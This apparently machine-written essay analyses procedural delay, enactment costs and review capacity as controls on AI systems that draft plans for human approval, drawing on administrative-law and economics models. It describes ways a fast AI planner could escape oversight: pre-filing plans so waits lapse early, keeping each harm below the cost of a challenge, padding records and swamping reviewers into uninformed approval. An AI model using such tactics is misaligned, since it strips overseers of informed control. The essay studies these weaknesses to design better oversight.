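# Procedural delay as a control on AI planners that work at machine speed

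## How procedure restrains an agency, and what changes when an AI drafts the plans

Procedural delay is the time and work that a legal procedure requires between a decision to act and the action. A US federal agency that wants to issue a regulation must usually publish a draft, take public comments, answer the important ones, send the finished rule to Congress and wait some weeks for it to take effect. Political scientists have long treated these requirements as a way for a legislature to control the agencies it creates. Lawyers more often complain about them and call the result "ossification".

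Legislatures wrote these procedures for planners who work at about the same pace as their reviewers. A planner is whoever drafts proposals for action, and a reviewer is a person or body that must examine a plan before it takes effect. An AI system can draft a plan in minutes and immediately start the next. How much the procedures still restrain an agency that uses such a system depends on how they restrained it before.

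### The delegation problem

A legislature has neither the time nor the knowledge to set every emission limit or hospital fee, so it gives that power to an agency whose staff know the subject. The staff may then use the power for their own ends. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the legislature) needs a task done and an agent (the agency) does it without full supervision.

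*The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), gives three conditions under which the principal loses by delegating: the agent can act without the principal's informed consent in advance, the two want different outcomes, and the principal cannot undo the agent's decision without cost. Consent is informed only if the principal knows at least as much as the agent about what the action will do.

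Policy can depart from the compromise behind a statute in two ways, which *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) calls agency drift and political drift. In agency drift, officials follow their own agenda. In political drift, an elected politician, often the president, pressures the agency to depart from a compromise that other politicians wrote into the law.

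A legislature can control an agency ex post, by responding to a decision with hearings, budget cuts or a new law that overturns it. It can also control the agency ex ante, by setting requirements that the agency must meet before it acts. Close supervision takes up staff time, so legislators often rely on what political scientists call fire alarms, leaving the groups that a policy affects to monitor the agency and stepping in when one complains. McNollgast's model implies that a group won't complain about harm smaller than the cost of a challenge. If a challenge costs a group $100,000 in lawyers and experts, the agency can do that group $90,000 worth of harm without drawing a complaint.

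### Why reversal afterwards often fails

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why Congress's threat to punish an agency is weaker than its power to abolish one suggests.

Suppose that the strictness of a pollution policy runs from 0 to 10. The House prefers 3, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and they settle on a law at 5. The agency then issues a rule at 7. Both chambers want to return to 5, but the president prefers 7 to 5 and vetoes the correction. The rule stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto. Now suppose that the agency issues a rule at 10 instead. Everyone wants a correction, but the president will sign only a bill that is at least as close to 8 as the rule is, so the lowest figure Congress can get is about 6. The agency has put the original 5 out of reach by moving the starting point of the negotiation,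 even though nobody's preferences have changed and everyone saw what it did.

The model covers a single round, and McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings allow more complicated patterns. An agency that must ask for its budget every year has reason to be careful. But the core of the argument holds as long as the parties to a law disagree among themselves, which they usually do. A new rule also becomes harder to reverse over time, because the people who gain from it organise to defend it.

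McCubbins and colleagues concluded that politicians do best to stop a deviation before it becomes the status quo. Procedures that make an agency move slowly and in public keep it from changing policy before politicians can respond. Politicians hear from their constituents while the old bargain is still in force, and a blanket agreement to block deviations is easier to reach before anyone knows who would gain from a particular one. In a 1987 paper quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, the three had already proposed that much of administrative law exists to help "elected politicians retain control of policymaking".

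The history of the main American statute fits this reading fairly well. In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill to bind his New Deal agencies with formal procedures. Six years later, with Roosevelt dead and a Republican president in prospect, New Deal Democrats supported the Administrative Procedure Act. McNollgast argues that they now wanted to make their policies hard to undo. Most legal scholars have given a less political but compatible account, in which the Act wrote down standards of fairness that the courts had already worked out.

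*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare payment reform, found the agency more responsive to physicians who expected fee cuts than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This is evidence against another part of the theory, that procedure tilts an agency's decisions towards the groups a law was meant to favour. The argument about slowness does not depend on that part.

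### Commenting, reporting and waiting

American agencies make most of their important rules through a procedure called notice-and-comment. The statute, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires little. An agency that wants to halve the amount of a solvent that factories may release must publish a notice that cites its legal authority and describes the proposal, then let anyone submit data, views or arguments. After considering them, it issues the rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and publishes it at least 30 days before it takes effect. The agency may skip the notice and the comments if it finds, for good cause, that they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

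*Optimal Ossification* (Nielson, 2018) describes how courts, presidents and later Congresses have added a good deal to this procedure. The agency must now disclose the data behind its solvent limit. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so the agency has to foresee at the start where it may end up. It must respond to every significant comment. For a costly rule, it may also have to write a cost-benefit analysis, which a White House office reviews. A court may then examine whether the agency reasoned properly. Scholars dispute how much time these steps add.

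A reporting duty is simpler. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each rule it issues to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, with a short statement and the proposed effective date. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) gives the example of a Coast Guard rule that sets up a safety zone on a river for a New Year's Eve fireworks show. GAO accepts the filing by email, but the House and the Senate still require paper copies.

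For major rules, those with large economic effects, the same Act adds a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass between reporting a plan and carrying it out. A major rule may not take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the government's daily gazette publishes it, whichever is later. The sponsors wanted Congress to have a chance to disapprove a rule before businesses spent money complying with it. If Congress does nothing, the rule takes effect, so the default on expiry (what happens to a plan when the wait ends without a decision) is approval.

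Congress once had a quicker way to stop an agency. Hundreds of statutes let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, cancel an agency's decision by a vote, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) lists reporting duties and "report-and-wait" provisions among the tools that remain. A drafter can choose how to count the days of a wait as well as how many to require. A 1978 airline law, which the Supreme Court describes in an opinion on FindLaw, held back certain rules for 30 *legislative* days after two committees had received them. Legislative days are, roughly, days on which Congress sits, so the wait ran only while the reviewers were at work.

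### What the slowness does

All of these requirements slow an agency down, and the slowness can restrain the agency through three different mechanisms.

Procedure can make it expensive for a planner to act. Data, analysis and answers to comments take staff and money. These are part of a rule's enactment cost, which is everything a planner must spend or give up to get one plan through the procedure. McNollgast's 1999 article points out that an agency may drop a policy it could defend in court because assembling the defence would cost too much. Enactment cost can therefore stop a plan that no outsider has read. Whether it stops the right plans depends on what the planner stands to gain.

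Slowness can also postpone the action. The old rule stays in force for another two months or two years, and whoever gains from it keeps gaining. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the timing of a law can therefore matter as much as its content. Nielson describes a way that delay could help agencies themselves. A company will hesitate to build a plant that takes ten years to pay for itself if the next administration can cancel the incentive in four. If changing a rule takes a long time, the company can rely on the rule more, and the agency doesn't have to offer as much to get the plant built.

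The remaining mechanism is time to object. Nielson observes that most people do not follow the details of any policy, and that they need time to find out what an agency proposes, to organise for or against it, or to start adapting. McNollgast adds that, because taking part is expensive, politicians can use participation to tell which groups care enough to cause trouble later. Unlike the charge and the postponement, this mechanism works only if somebody uses the time.

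In a human agency, the three mechanisms operate together. If a team of lawyers and engineers spends a year and a half on the solvent rule, the agency pays their salaries for that time, the rule takes effect at least that much later, and the solvent makers get plenty of warning. Observers have therefore had little practical need to ask which mechanism restrained the agency.

### When an AI drafts the plans

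An AI system can draft plans that people approve and something else carries out. For example, it might propose changes to a city's bus routes for a transport committee to approve and the bus company to run. The delegation problem arises as soon as the system works towards something slightly different from what the committee wants, such as shorter average journeys at the expense of a few remote estates, and the committee cannot easily tell. This can happen even if the system is neither hostile nor mistaken.

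Some familiar ex post controls work poorly on an AI planner. McNollgast describes how Congress can wear down an agency's leaders with endless hearings or cut their budget, and how officials who foresee this restrain themselves. An AI system has no career to lose, and although sanctions can still reach the company or department that runs it, they affect its drafts only indirectly. Restraint therefore has to come more from controls that apply before a plan takes effect, the most common of which is delay.

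Separating latency from throughput helps show what delay can do to a fast planner. Latency is the time one plan takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of plans completed per day. A dairy that makes ten wheels of cheese a day and ages each one for 60 days has a latency of 60 days and a throughput of ten wheels a day. If the dairy decides to age its cheese for 120 days, its customers get no new wheels for two months, but then ten wheels a day leave the cellar again. Latency has doubled, while throughput has returned to its old level. The dairy would have to make cheese more slowly only if the cellar ran out of room.

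A waiting period delays each plan but doesn't stop the planner from drafting more in the meantime. Suppose an AI system drafts 50 plans a day and each must wait 60 days. No plans come due for the first 60 days, but after that 50 come due every day. Lengthening the wait to a year would postpone the first plans further without reducing the number that come due each day afterwards.

Human staff can also turn to other work while a rule waits, so the difference is one of degree. But they soon run out of hours. The same few experts who wrote one proposal must answer the comments on it before they can give much thought to another, and this work limits the number of rules an agency can make far more than the formal wait does. An AI system can run many copies of itself at once, each working on a different plan. It is limited by its computing budget and by whatever it needs from outside, such as a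 laboratory measurement, a site visit or a signature. Carrying out the approved plans does not slow it down, because the bus company runs the routes.

AI drafting therefore affects the three mechanisms differently. A 60-day wait still delays any single plan by 60 days, however quickly the plan was drafted. But the wait provides less of the stability that Nielson values, because a planner that can file a replacement on the day a rule takes effect has to leave the rule in place for only one waiting period. The burden of procedure shrinks where it consisted of writing and analysis, but remains where the planner must pay a fee, produce a real measurement or bear liability for the outcome.

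The time to object is the most vulnerable of the three. Sixty days is generous for one plan, but not when 3,000 plans are pending at once and reviewers must cover them all in the same 60 days. The limit is then review capacity, the number of plans per day that reviewers can examine at the required depth, and a longer wait does not increase it. Fire alarms also become less effective. If every challenge costs $100,000, a planner can propose a hundred plans that each do a group $90,000 of harm, and none is worth contesting on its own.

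If a human must sign every plan, the AI system cannot act without consent, but under McNollgast's definition that consent must also be informed. A committee that signs plans it has not had time to understand has not given informed consent, and the planner, which chose what to show the committee, keeps most of the power that the signature was meant to withhold.

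## Models of procedural cost: when a burden disciplines the planner

A burden placed on every plan stops the bad ones only if the planner values them less than the good ones and the burden exceeds their value to the planner. Economists and legal scholars have worked out both conditions for human agencies by treating procedure as a cost. Most of that cost used to come from skilled work, which an AI system does for very little money.

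### A price on action

*Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that must decide whether to act, for example by banning asbestos, or leave things as they are. If the agency acts, it gains b, the total value it places on the ban's effects. An overseer, such as a court, a legislature or the White House, gains b − s, where s measures how much more sceptical of the ban the overseer is than the agency. If the overseer favours the ban more than the agency does, s is negative. Both prefer a ban that saves more lives per dollar, and they disagree only about how good a ban has to be to justify acting.

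The overseer cannot see b, but it can set an enactment cost k, which the agency pays only if it acts. The agency then acts when b is greater than k, while the overseer wants it to act only when b is greater than s. Setting k equal to s makes the two conditions the same. If a ban would cost builders $3 million that the overseer counts and the agency ignores, a procedure that costs the agency $3 million makes it behave as though it cared about builders. To set k, the overseer has to know how far its values differ from the agency's, but it doesn't need to know anything about asbestos.

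In this model, k burdens the agency without directly making the overseer richer or poorer, so it can represent extra procedure but not a budget cut. It can also be negative, as when a statute makes the agency justify a decision *not* to act. Stephenson assumes that the overseer fixes k in advance and does not overturn the agency's decision later, and he admits that this is a strong assumption.

### What the agency takes the trouble to learn

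If the agency already knew b, setting k = s would be enough. In the full model, the agency starts out knowing only the expected value of b, μ, and decides how much to spend on research. Spending more gives it a better chance of learning the true b. The overseer sees neither the spending nor the result.

Research is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose that a rule is equally likely to be worth $2 million or $10 million to the agency, so that μ is $6 million. The value of finding out which then depends on k:

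| Enactment cost k | What the agency does if it learns nothing | Value of learning b |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Acts | $0 |
| $3 million | Acts | $0.5 million |
| $5 million | Acts | $1.5 million |
| $6 million | Either | $2 million |
| $8 million | Does not act | $1 million |
| $10 million | Does not act | $0 |

At k = $5 million, an agency that acts without knowing b expects to gain $1 million. An agency that knows b acts only when b is $10 million, so it gains $5 million half the time, or $2.5 million on average. Knowing b is therefore worth $1.5 million.

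Stephenson proved the general result that raising k makes an agency learn more if it would act without research (μ is greater than k), and learn less if it would not. Research is most valuable when k equals μ, because the agency would otherwise be indifferent between acting and not acting.

He applies the same reasoning to police officers who ask a magistrate for a search warrant. Suppose the magistrate cannot really judge the application, but it takes a day to prepare. An officer who would otherwise search on a hunch will investigate more, because a fruitless search now also wastes that day. An officer who would search only with firm evidence will investigate less, because the day of preparation makes a search less worthwhile even when the investigation succeeds.

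The overseer benefits from the agency's research and bears only part of its cost, so it wants more research than the agency would choose. Its best k is therefore above s and at most μ. If s is $3 million and μ is $6 million, the overseer will set k above $3 million. It will lose some rules it would have liked, but the agency will know more about the rest. Even an overseer that agrees with the agency about everything will want some burden on an agency inclined to act. For example, the White House office that reviews regulations could sensibly impose costs on a rule it likes as much as the agency does. If an uninformed agency would not act, lowering k encourages research instead, and the best k may even be a subsidy.

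Cheaper drafting moves an agency to a higher row of the table. If most of its $5 million cost was for analysis and legal writing, and k falls to $1 million, the agency will act whatever the value of b, so it gains nothing by learning b. The overseer then receives more rules, which the agency has had less reason to check.

When the same burden k applies to every departure from the status quo, b stands for the best version of a plan the agency can find. A system that compares 300 versions will usually find one that looks better than the best of three, so the same k stops fewer plans. Stephenson shows that an overseer who can set different burdens for different options can increase the agency's expertise by placing a heavier burden on the option an uninformed agency would pick. If that option is an outright ban, for example, the overseer would burden it more heavily than warning labels.

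### Burdens as screens

An enactment cost can also give the overseer information. *The Price of Public Action* (Stephenson 2008) makes this argument about courts that review laws for their effect on constitutional rights. A court might think a law against speech that is likely to start a riot is justified only if the chance of a riot is above 20 per cent. The government will insist that the chance is high, the speaker will insist that it is low, and the court has no good way to tell who is right. But if the court upholds such laws only when the legislature has explained them at length and drafted them narrowly, the legislature will take that trouble only for laws it values highly. The trouble it takes is then better evidence than its assertions. Such a burden is a costly screen, which filters out low-value plans by making them not worth submitting.

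Time spent on a bill burdens legislators mainly because they could have spent it on another bill, a constituent or a campaign. An AI system that can run another copy of itself gives up almost nothing when it spends an hour on a plan.

Stephenson sets four conditions for the screen to work, and claims only that they hold often enough to matter. One is that the planner must want a plan more when the plan is more valuable, even if it wants all such plans too much. He distinguishes officials who undervalue a right from officials who are hostile to it. California prison officials who separated new inmates by race for their first 60 days wanted to prevent violence, and evidence that the policy degraded prisoners would have made them like it less. The Southern legislatures that passed segregation laws wanted to degrade the people they segregated. A burden on the prison officials lets through separation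 where violence is a serious danger, but a burden on the segregationists lets through their worst laws, because they want those most.

The bus-planning system that shortens average journeys at the expense of remote estates is similar to the case of the prison officials. It undervalues the estates, and a procedural burden would keep it from cutting them off to save a few seconds. If a system's measure of success instead rose with the harm its plans caused, the most harmful plans would be the ones that got past the burden.

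The planner must also know more than the reviewer about what a plan will do, and the reviewer must know roughly what the planner wants. A court can infer a legislature's leanings from its past decisions and from the pressures of elections, which favour organised groups and quick, visible results. An AI system also leaves a long record of decisions, but reviewers know less in general about what such systems overvalue, and an update may change what a system overvalues.

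A further condition is that the burden must hurt the planner more than it hurts society. The public loses little if the agency's staff write a long justification in time they would have spent at leisure, but it loses a lot if they would have been inspecting factories. An AI system can write a superfluous analysis so easily that society loses almost nothing, but for the same reason the planner loses almost nothing either.

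The overseer must be able to impose a burden large and predictable enough to change what the planner does. AI drafting threatens this condition most directly. Courts cannot tax a legislature for passing a bill; they can only refuse to uphold the law until the legislature has done certain work. A reviewer who can demand only written work from an AI planner is in the same position, except that the work now takes little effort.

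### The price of a patent

*Costly Screens and Patent Examination* (Masur, 2010) described the expense of obtaining a patent as a costly screen, and *Costly Intellectual Property* (Fagundes and Masur, 2012) extended the argument. In their account, American patent examiners are bad at stopping bad applications because they earn bonuses for the number they process, a rejection takes more work than a grant, and a rejected applicant can file again without limit. But the average successful applicant spends about $22,000, so the procedure probably deters people who expect a patent to bring in less than that, even when the examination itself achieves nothing.

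Whether this helps depends on which inventions people hold back. Fagundes and Masur argue that the screen removes the right patents, because a patent worth little to its owner is also worth little to the public, or does harm by obstructing other inventors. Copyright is different, because a book may earn its author almost nothing and still be worth a great deal to readers. A $22,000 procedure for copyright would therefore suppress books worth having. Some of an AI system's plans will resemble such books. A shelter at one bus stop may matter a lot to a few elderly passengers while barely changing the average journey time, and a burden heavy enough to stop trivial plans would stop the shelter too.

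Fagundes and Masur treat a fee and an equal amount of paperwork as equivalent, since an applicant who loses $22,000 is equally deterred either way. This equivalence holds only while the paperwork costs that much. The patent office's own fees are small, while a good law firm charges $11,000 to $15,000 just to prepare an application on a complex technology. Most of the deterrent is therefore the price of skilled writing and argument. If software did that work for $100, the fees would remain but most of the deterrent would be gone. Experiments on AI-written applications can test this prediction.

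Ford (2016), in *The Patent Spiral*, doubts that the screen worked well even when people did the writing. In his example, an obviously invalid patent costs $30,000 to obtain but is worth $150,000 as a threat, because companies would rather settle than pay for a lawsuit, so the cost will not put anyone off. Ford cites a study of 3,278 patent suits that ended in 2013, brought by firms that do not use the patents in their own products. Of these, 52 per cent ended within six months. This suggests that many were nuisance claims but doesn't prove it, since strong claims can settle early too.

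Ford also describes how the cost of filing and the quality of examination affect each other. When patents are cheap, more applications arrive, and a large office cannot examine them all equally well. Bad patents then become easier to get, which makes it worth filing more of them. Drafting that takes little effort could start the same cycle in any body that reviews plans, even if its reviewers had been doing good work. Ford adds that if the benefit of examination comes mainly from its cost, the office could drop the busywork and sell patents for $30,000.

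### Effort the overseer can see

Procedure can also change what kind of work the planner does. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an overseer that can only accept or reject a rule and cannot judge its quality directly. The overseer sees some of the agency's effort, such as the length of the record and the replies to comments, but not the rest, such as informal conversations with engineers. Both kinds of effort improve the rule, and each extra hour burdens the agency more than the one before.

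Suppose the agency spends x months on the written record and y months on fieldwork, the quality of the rule is 4√x + 4√y, and the effort costs the agency (x + y)²/2 on the same scale. Left alone, the agency spends one month on each. Quality is then 8, the cost is 2, and the net gain is 6.

Suppose the overseer wants a quality of nearly 9. Because it cannot see the fieldwork, it insists on a longer record instead of asking for more fieldwork. The agency spends about 2.4 months on the record and cuts the fieldwork to half a month because its staff are tired and it is short of money. Quality rises from 8 to about 9. Dividing the same effort equally between the record and the fieldwork would have produced 9.6.

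In general, an agency that must satisfy such an overseer puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into what it can't. The rule is still better than it would have been with no oversight, because total effort goes up. The agency may also give up on the new rule. In the example, its net gain has fallen from 6 to about 4.8, so if the old rule is worth 5 to the agency, it will keep the old rule, even though dividing the effort equally would have given it about 5.5 and given the overseer a better rule.

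In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the value of oversight depends on what is wrong with the agency. If its officials are lazy but want roughly what society wants, a demanding overseer helps, as long as it does not deter them from regulating altogether. If they work hard towards the wrong goals, oversight helps only when it stops them from regulating. An AI planner is more likely to have the wrong goals than to be lazy, so this result is a reason not to rely on demanding more effort from it.

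The model also gives a reason for optimism about AI drafting, since a record that takes no effort to write doesn't take time away from fieldwork, and the planner can do more of both. But in the model, a longer record means a better rule because the agency learned something by compiling it. An AI system can produce 400 pages of replies to comments without changing its plan. An overseer that still treats length as evidence of quality will then approve plans it should have rejected.

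### Prices or prohibitions

An overseer can also forbid some choices outright. *Discretion Rather than Rules* (Gailmard, 2008) compares two ways for a legislature to control a better-informed agency. The legislature can restrict the agency to a range, say a solvent limit between 40 and 70 parts per million, and let it choose freely within that range. Or it can pass what Gailmard calls a menu law, which attaches a different reward or penalty to each choice so that the agency's choice reveals what it knows.

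Gailmard found that the best restriction is a single unbroken range, but that such a range is not in general the best instrument available. The menu depends on the legislature keeping its word. Once the agency's choice has revealed what the agency knows, the legislature may prefer another policy and refuse to honour the terms. If the legislature cannot commit in advance, the best range serves it better than the best menu.

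Stephenson cites an earlier version of this work for the view that costs are usually better than prohibitions, with only a few special exceptions. The published article treats the inability to commit as a prominent feature of politics, which makes the exceptions seem less unusual.

Prohibitions have another advantage when plans are easy to draft. If a transport committee rules out any plan that leaves an estate without a bus, the rule is as strict for the thousandth plan as for the first. But the committee has to know in advance what to forbid, and it loses the occasional plan that would have justified an exception. A price requires less foresight, but somebody has to make sure the planner pays it.

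### What delay adds to the price

Stephenson counts the "costs and delays" of White House review together as enactment cost. This is reasonable for an agency whose staff are busy throughout, but a model of a planner that drafts in minutes and then waits needs to treat them separately.

Suppose that a plan would be worth b dollars to the planner if it took effect today. The planner pays a drafting cost a immediately, and the plan takes effect after a wait of D years. The planner discounts the future at a rate of r a year, meaning that it values a dollar next year at slightly less than a dollar now. The plan is worth submitting if

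b·exp(−rD) > a, or equivalently b > a·exp(rD).

The economists Lindsay and Feigenbaum's model of waiting lists, as described in Clemson University (2005) lecture notes, uses a condition of the same form. People join a list if the good, after allowing for the wait, is still worth more than the cost of joining. The model reduces the good's value over the wait at a rate that includes both discounting and decay in the value itself.

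Suppose a short routine plan costs $4,000 in staff time or $2 in computing, the discount rate r is 10 per cent a year, and the delay D is 60 days, or 0.164 years. Then exp(rD) is about 1.0166, so the staff will submit any plan worth more than about $4,066 to them, and the AI system will submit any plan worth more than about $2.03.

The wait itself adds $66 to the staff's threshold and three cents to the AI system's. Nearly all of the staff's restraint comes from the $4,000. Doubling the wait to 120 days would raise the AI system's threshold to $2.07, and a ten-year wait would raise it to $5.44. Delay alone would take about 76 years to raise it to $4,000, because exp(rD) would have to reach 2,000.

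Delay multiplies the drafting cost, while a charge adds to it. Over 60 days the multiplier is close to one, so a drafting cost of two dollars stays at about two dollars. Delay can still be expensive for the planner, since a plan worth $10 million loses about $163,000 of its value over that time. But a planner that expects to gain $9.8 million will still submit the plan. Because delay takes the same percentage from every plan, it costs most on the most valuable plans and hardly affects the trivial ones that a screen is supposed to remove.

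Even this small effect depends on the planner paying first and benefiting later. If it paid its costs only when the plan took effect, the wait would discount costs and benefits equally, and the threshold would not move. The effect also depends on the discount rate r, which for an AI system is set by its designers or instructions. A system told to save as many passenger minutes as possible, with no preference for early ones and no end date, has an r of zero, so its threshold stays at $2 however long it waits.

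The AI system's lower threshold lets through harmful plans as well as useful ones. Suppose, using Stephenson's s, that every plan also imposes $3,000 of costs on other people, which the planner ignores and the reviewer counts. The reviewer then wants only plans worth more than $3,000 to the planner. The staff's threshold of $4,066 excluded all the harmful plans, although nobody designed it to, along with some mildly useful ones worth between $3,000 and $4,066. The AI system submits those useful plans, but it also submits every plan worth between $2.03 and $3,000, each of which does more harm than good. A charge of about $2,950 at filing would raise its threshold to $3,000.

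The number of extra plans depends on how many small opportunities exist. If the number of possible plans worth more than a given sum is inversely proportional to that sum, cutting the threshold by a factor of 2,000 lets in 2,000 times as many plans. That distribution is a guess, and a bus network may run out of things to change. But small improvements are usually far more common than large ones, so the increase is likely to be large.

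### When waiting still deters

The figure of 76 years accounts only for ordinary discounting, but many plans also lose value as they go out of date. A timetable based on September's passenger numbers may fit poorly by December. This loss of value adds to r, as in the waiting-list model, and can be much larger than 10 per cent a year.

If a plan loses half its value every 30 days, a 60-day wait takes away three-quarters of it. The threshold roughly quadruples, to about $16,300 for the staff and $8.13 for the AI system. The staff now give up many good plans, while the AI system still submits almost everything. For a 60-day wait to raise the AI system's threshold to $4,000, a plan would have to lose half its value about every five and a half days.

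Delay is much more effective against a plan with a deadline. The Coast Guard's safety zone for a New Year's Eve fireworks show, for example, would be useless if it took effect in February. If a plan must take effect within six weeks and the wait is 60 days, even an AI planner that can draft it without effort will not submit it. But delay blocks such plans because they are urgent, and an urgent plan may be good. Delay barely deters a harmful plan that would benefit the planner for decades.

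Cheap drafting also lets the planner get around waiting periods. It can draft plans for a hundred possible events for $200, file them all and let the waiting periods run in advance. When a bridge closes or a concert sells out, the matching plan is ready to take effect. Human staff, at $4,000 a plan, would spend $400,000 on the same preparation, most of it for events that never happen. This works only if filed plans stay valid until they are needed and there is no cap on how many can be pending at once.

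A change of leadership works like decay that happens all at once. Suppose a new minister cancels every plan still waiting, and ministers leave at random after two years on average. This risk raises r by 0.5, to 0.6 a year, and the thresholds rise to about $4,415 for the staff and $2.21 for the AI system. If everybody knows the handover date, it acts as a deadline instead, and a plan filed within the last 60 days has no chance. This prevents an outgoing leadership from rushing through changes, which fits the purpose that McCubbins and colleagues gave to slow procedures. The deadline has little effect outside those 60 days, and the AI system can redraft the cancelled plans to suit the new minister for $2 each.

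### Cheap research

An AI system also makes research cheaper. In Stephenson's model, the agency buys research until another dollar of it would improve decisions by less than a dollar. If the price of research falls and nothing else changes, the agency will know more at any given k. A system that can read every complaint about a bus route in a few minutes may well submit better plans than a planner who had time to read twenty.

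But the enactment cost has also fallen, and in the model this can remove the planner's reason to check what a plan is worth. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $9,000 to the planner, ignoring the small effect of the wait. Staff who face $4,000 of drafting costs would lose $3,000 on the poor version, so finding out first is worth $1,500 to them on average, and they will pay for a check that costs less than that. The AI system gains from either version after paying $2 to enact it. Knowing which one it has would not change what it does, so it has no reason to spend even ten cents on the check. If the plan imposes $3,000 of costs on other people, the reviewer would still want to know, because the poor version would then cost others more than it gains the planner.

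The result changes if the poor version would also hurt the planner. Suppose it would cost the planner $1,000 instead of earning it $1,000, because passengers would stop using the route and average journey times would get worse. The check is now worth about $500 to the AI system, which will run it if it costs pennies but would skip it if it took a $600 survey. Cheap research therefore makes an AI planner better at avoiding mistakes that count against its own objective, but gives it no reason to look for harm that its objective leaves out. Some facts also remain expensive for any planner to collect, because somebody has to stand at the bus stop and count the people waiting.

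## Models of review capacity: why a longer wait gives reviewers no more time per plan

Suppose a transport committee has four reviewers who each read plans for six hours a day, seven days a week, and a full review takes three hours. The committee has 24 hours of reviewing time a day, enough for eight plans. Its staff used to submit five a day. An AI system that replaces the staff submits 400 a day, which leaves 3.6 minutes to review each one. To review them all in full, the committee would need 1,200 hours a day, or 200 reviewers.

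### Hours needed and hours available

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint on any reviewing body as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs to examine one at the required depth, and C is the reviewing time available. The staff's plans needed 15 of the committee's 24 hours. The AI system's plans need 1,200, so the reviewers can cover only 2 per cent of the work. They can read eight plans properly and ignore 392, skim all 400, or do something in between.

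Naito applies the inequality only where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish that a submission is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for the errors, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. A committee that runs its own AI planner may not, because it could limit the system to eight plans a day. The overload arises if the committee sets no limit, or if bus companies and local councils can file their own AI-written plans.

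The inequality is a theoretical argument, and Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. Its arithmetic is hard to dispute, but an institution would have to establish from its own records how long a proper review takes and how quickly it can add reviewing time.

How many errors get through also depends on what a reviewer can find in a few minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each further minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. In their formula, the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error after r hours of review is

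p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)·exp(−κr),

where p₀ is the chance of an error before review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ measures the reviewer's skill.

Suppose that one plan in 20 has a serious flaw, that review could in principle find every flaw, and that a three-hour review finds 95 per cent of them. Then κ is about 1, and a 3.6-minute review finds about 6 per cent. When the staff wrote the plans, the reviewers caught a flawed one roughly every four days and missed one every 80 days. With the AI system, 20 flawed plans arrive each day, and the reviewers catch about one and miss about 19.

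The committee would record more caught errors than ever before. As Naito points out, an institution responds only to the errors it detects. More accurate drafting also helps less than one might expect, because the AI system would have to make a serious mistake in only about one plan in 30,000 to bring the missed errors back to one every 80 days. This comparison counts failures and ignores the benefits of the additional good plans, which is reasonable only where a single failure would be very harmful.

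### Approval without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes a similar argument about software companies in which AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves the result. It compares G, the rate at which the agents generate decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is at or below H, the reviewer can understand each change. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the reviewer has too little time per decision to do so and relies on signals such as a row of passed tests.

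Romanchuk and Bondar describe this as an abrupt change, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo's formula makes the loss gradual. If the loss is gradual, the committee should spend its 24 hours skimming all 400 plans, which catches about three times as many flawed ones as reading eight in full. If a reviewer needs some minimum time to understand a plan at all, skimming catches nothing and the committee should read the eight. Either way, about 19 of the 20 flawed plans get through each day unless the committee stops the plans it has not read.

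Romanchuk and Bondar say a "responsibility vacuum" exists when somebody makes a decision with irreversible effects and nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They define capacity as the ability to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into the decision, how it works and how it could fail. This is close to McNollgast's requirement that consent be informed. The vacuum will still arise even if everyone follows the prescribed procedure, because an approval record looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

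Their conclusion rests on five assumptions:

- The agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed number of people can verify them.
- A person must formally approve each decision.
- Nobody is responsible for a batch of decisions as a whole.
- The organisation puts speed ahead of careful checking.
- Responsibility attaches to individual decisions.

The assumption about speed is the easiest to question, because reviewers who don't have to keep up could spend three hours on each plan and let the rest wait. Romanchuk and Bondar propose remedies based on the other assumptions. An organisation can limit the number of decisions, make somebody answerable for whole batches, or openly let the system decide and accept the liability. They doubt that more automated tests would help, because a busy reviewer will look at the test results instead of the code.

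This argument also lacks measurements. Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate τ, and they hold that their conclusion requires only that it exist. If G can grow without limit, it will eventually exceed any multiple of H, so better tools can postpone the problem but not rule it out. A particular agency can't tell from this whether it has reached the threshold. A committee that receives plans at 50 times its capacity very probably has, but one that receives ten plans a day and can give each of them 2.4 hours may not have.

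### Doubling the wait

Suppose that each of the AI system's plans must wait 60 days before taking effect, and that the committee now doubles the wait to 120 days to give its reviewers more time. A result called Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, shows what happens. In a system that has settled down, the average number of items inside equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

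pending plans = plans per day × days pending.

At 400 new plans a day, a 60-day wait keeps 24,000 plans pending at any time, and a 120-day wait keeps 48,000. The reviewers work 1,440 hours in 60 days and 2,880 hours in 120, so each plan gets 3.6 minutes in either case. The longer wait leaves each plan open to review for twice as long, but the reviewers have to divide their time among twice as many plans.

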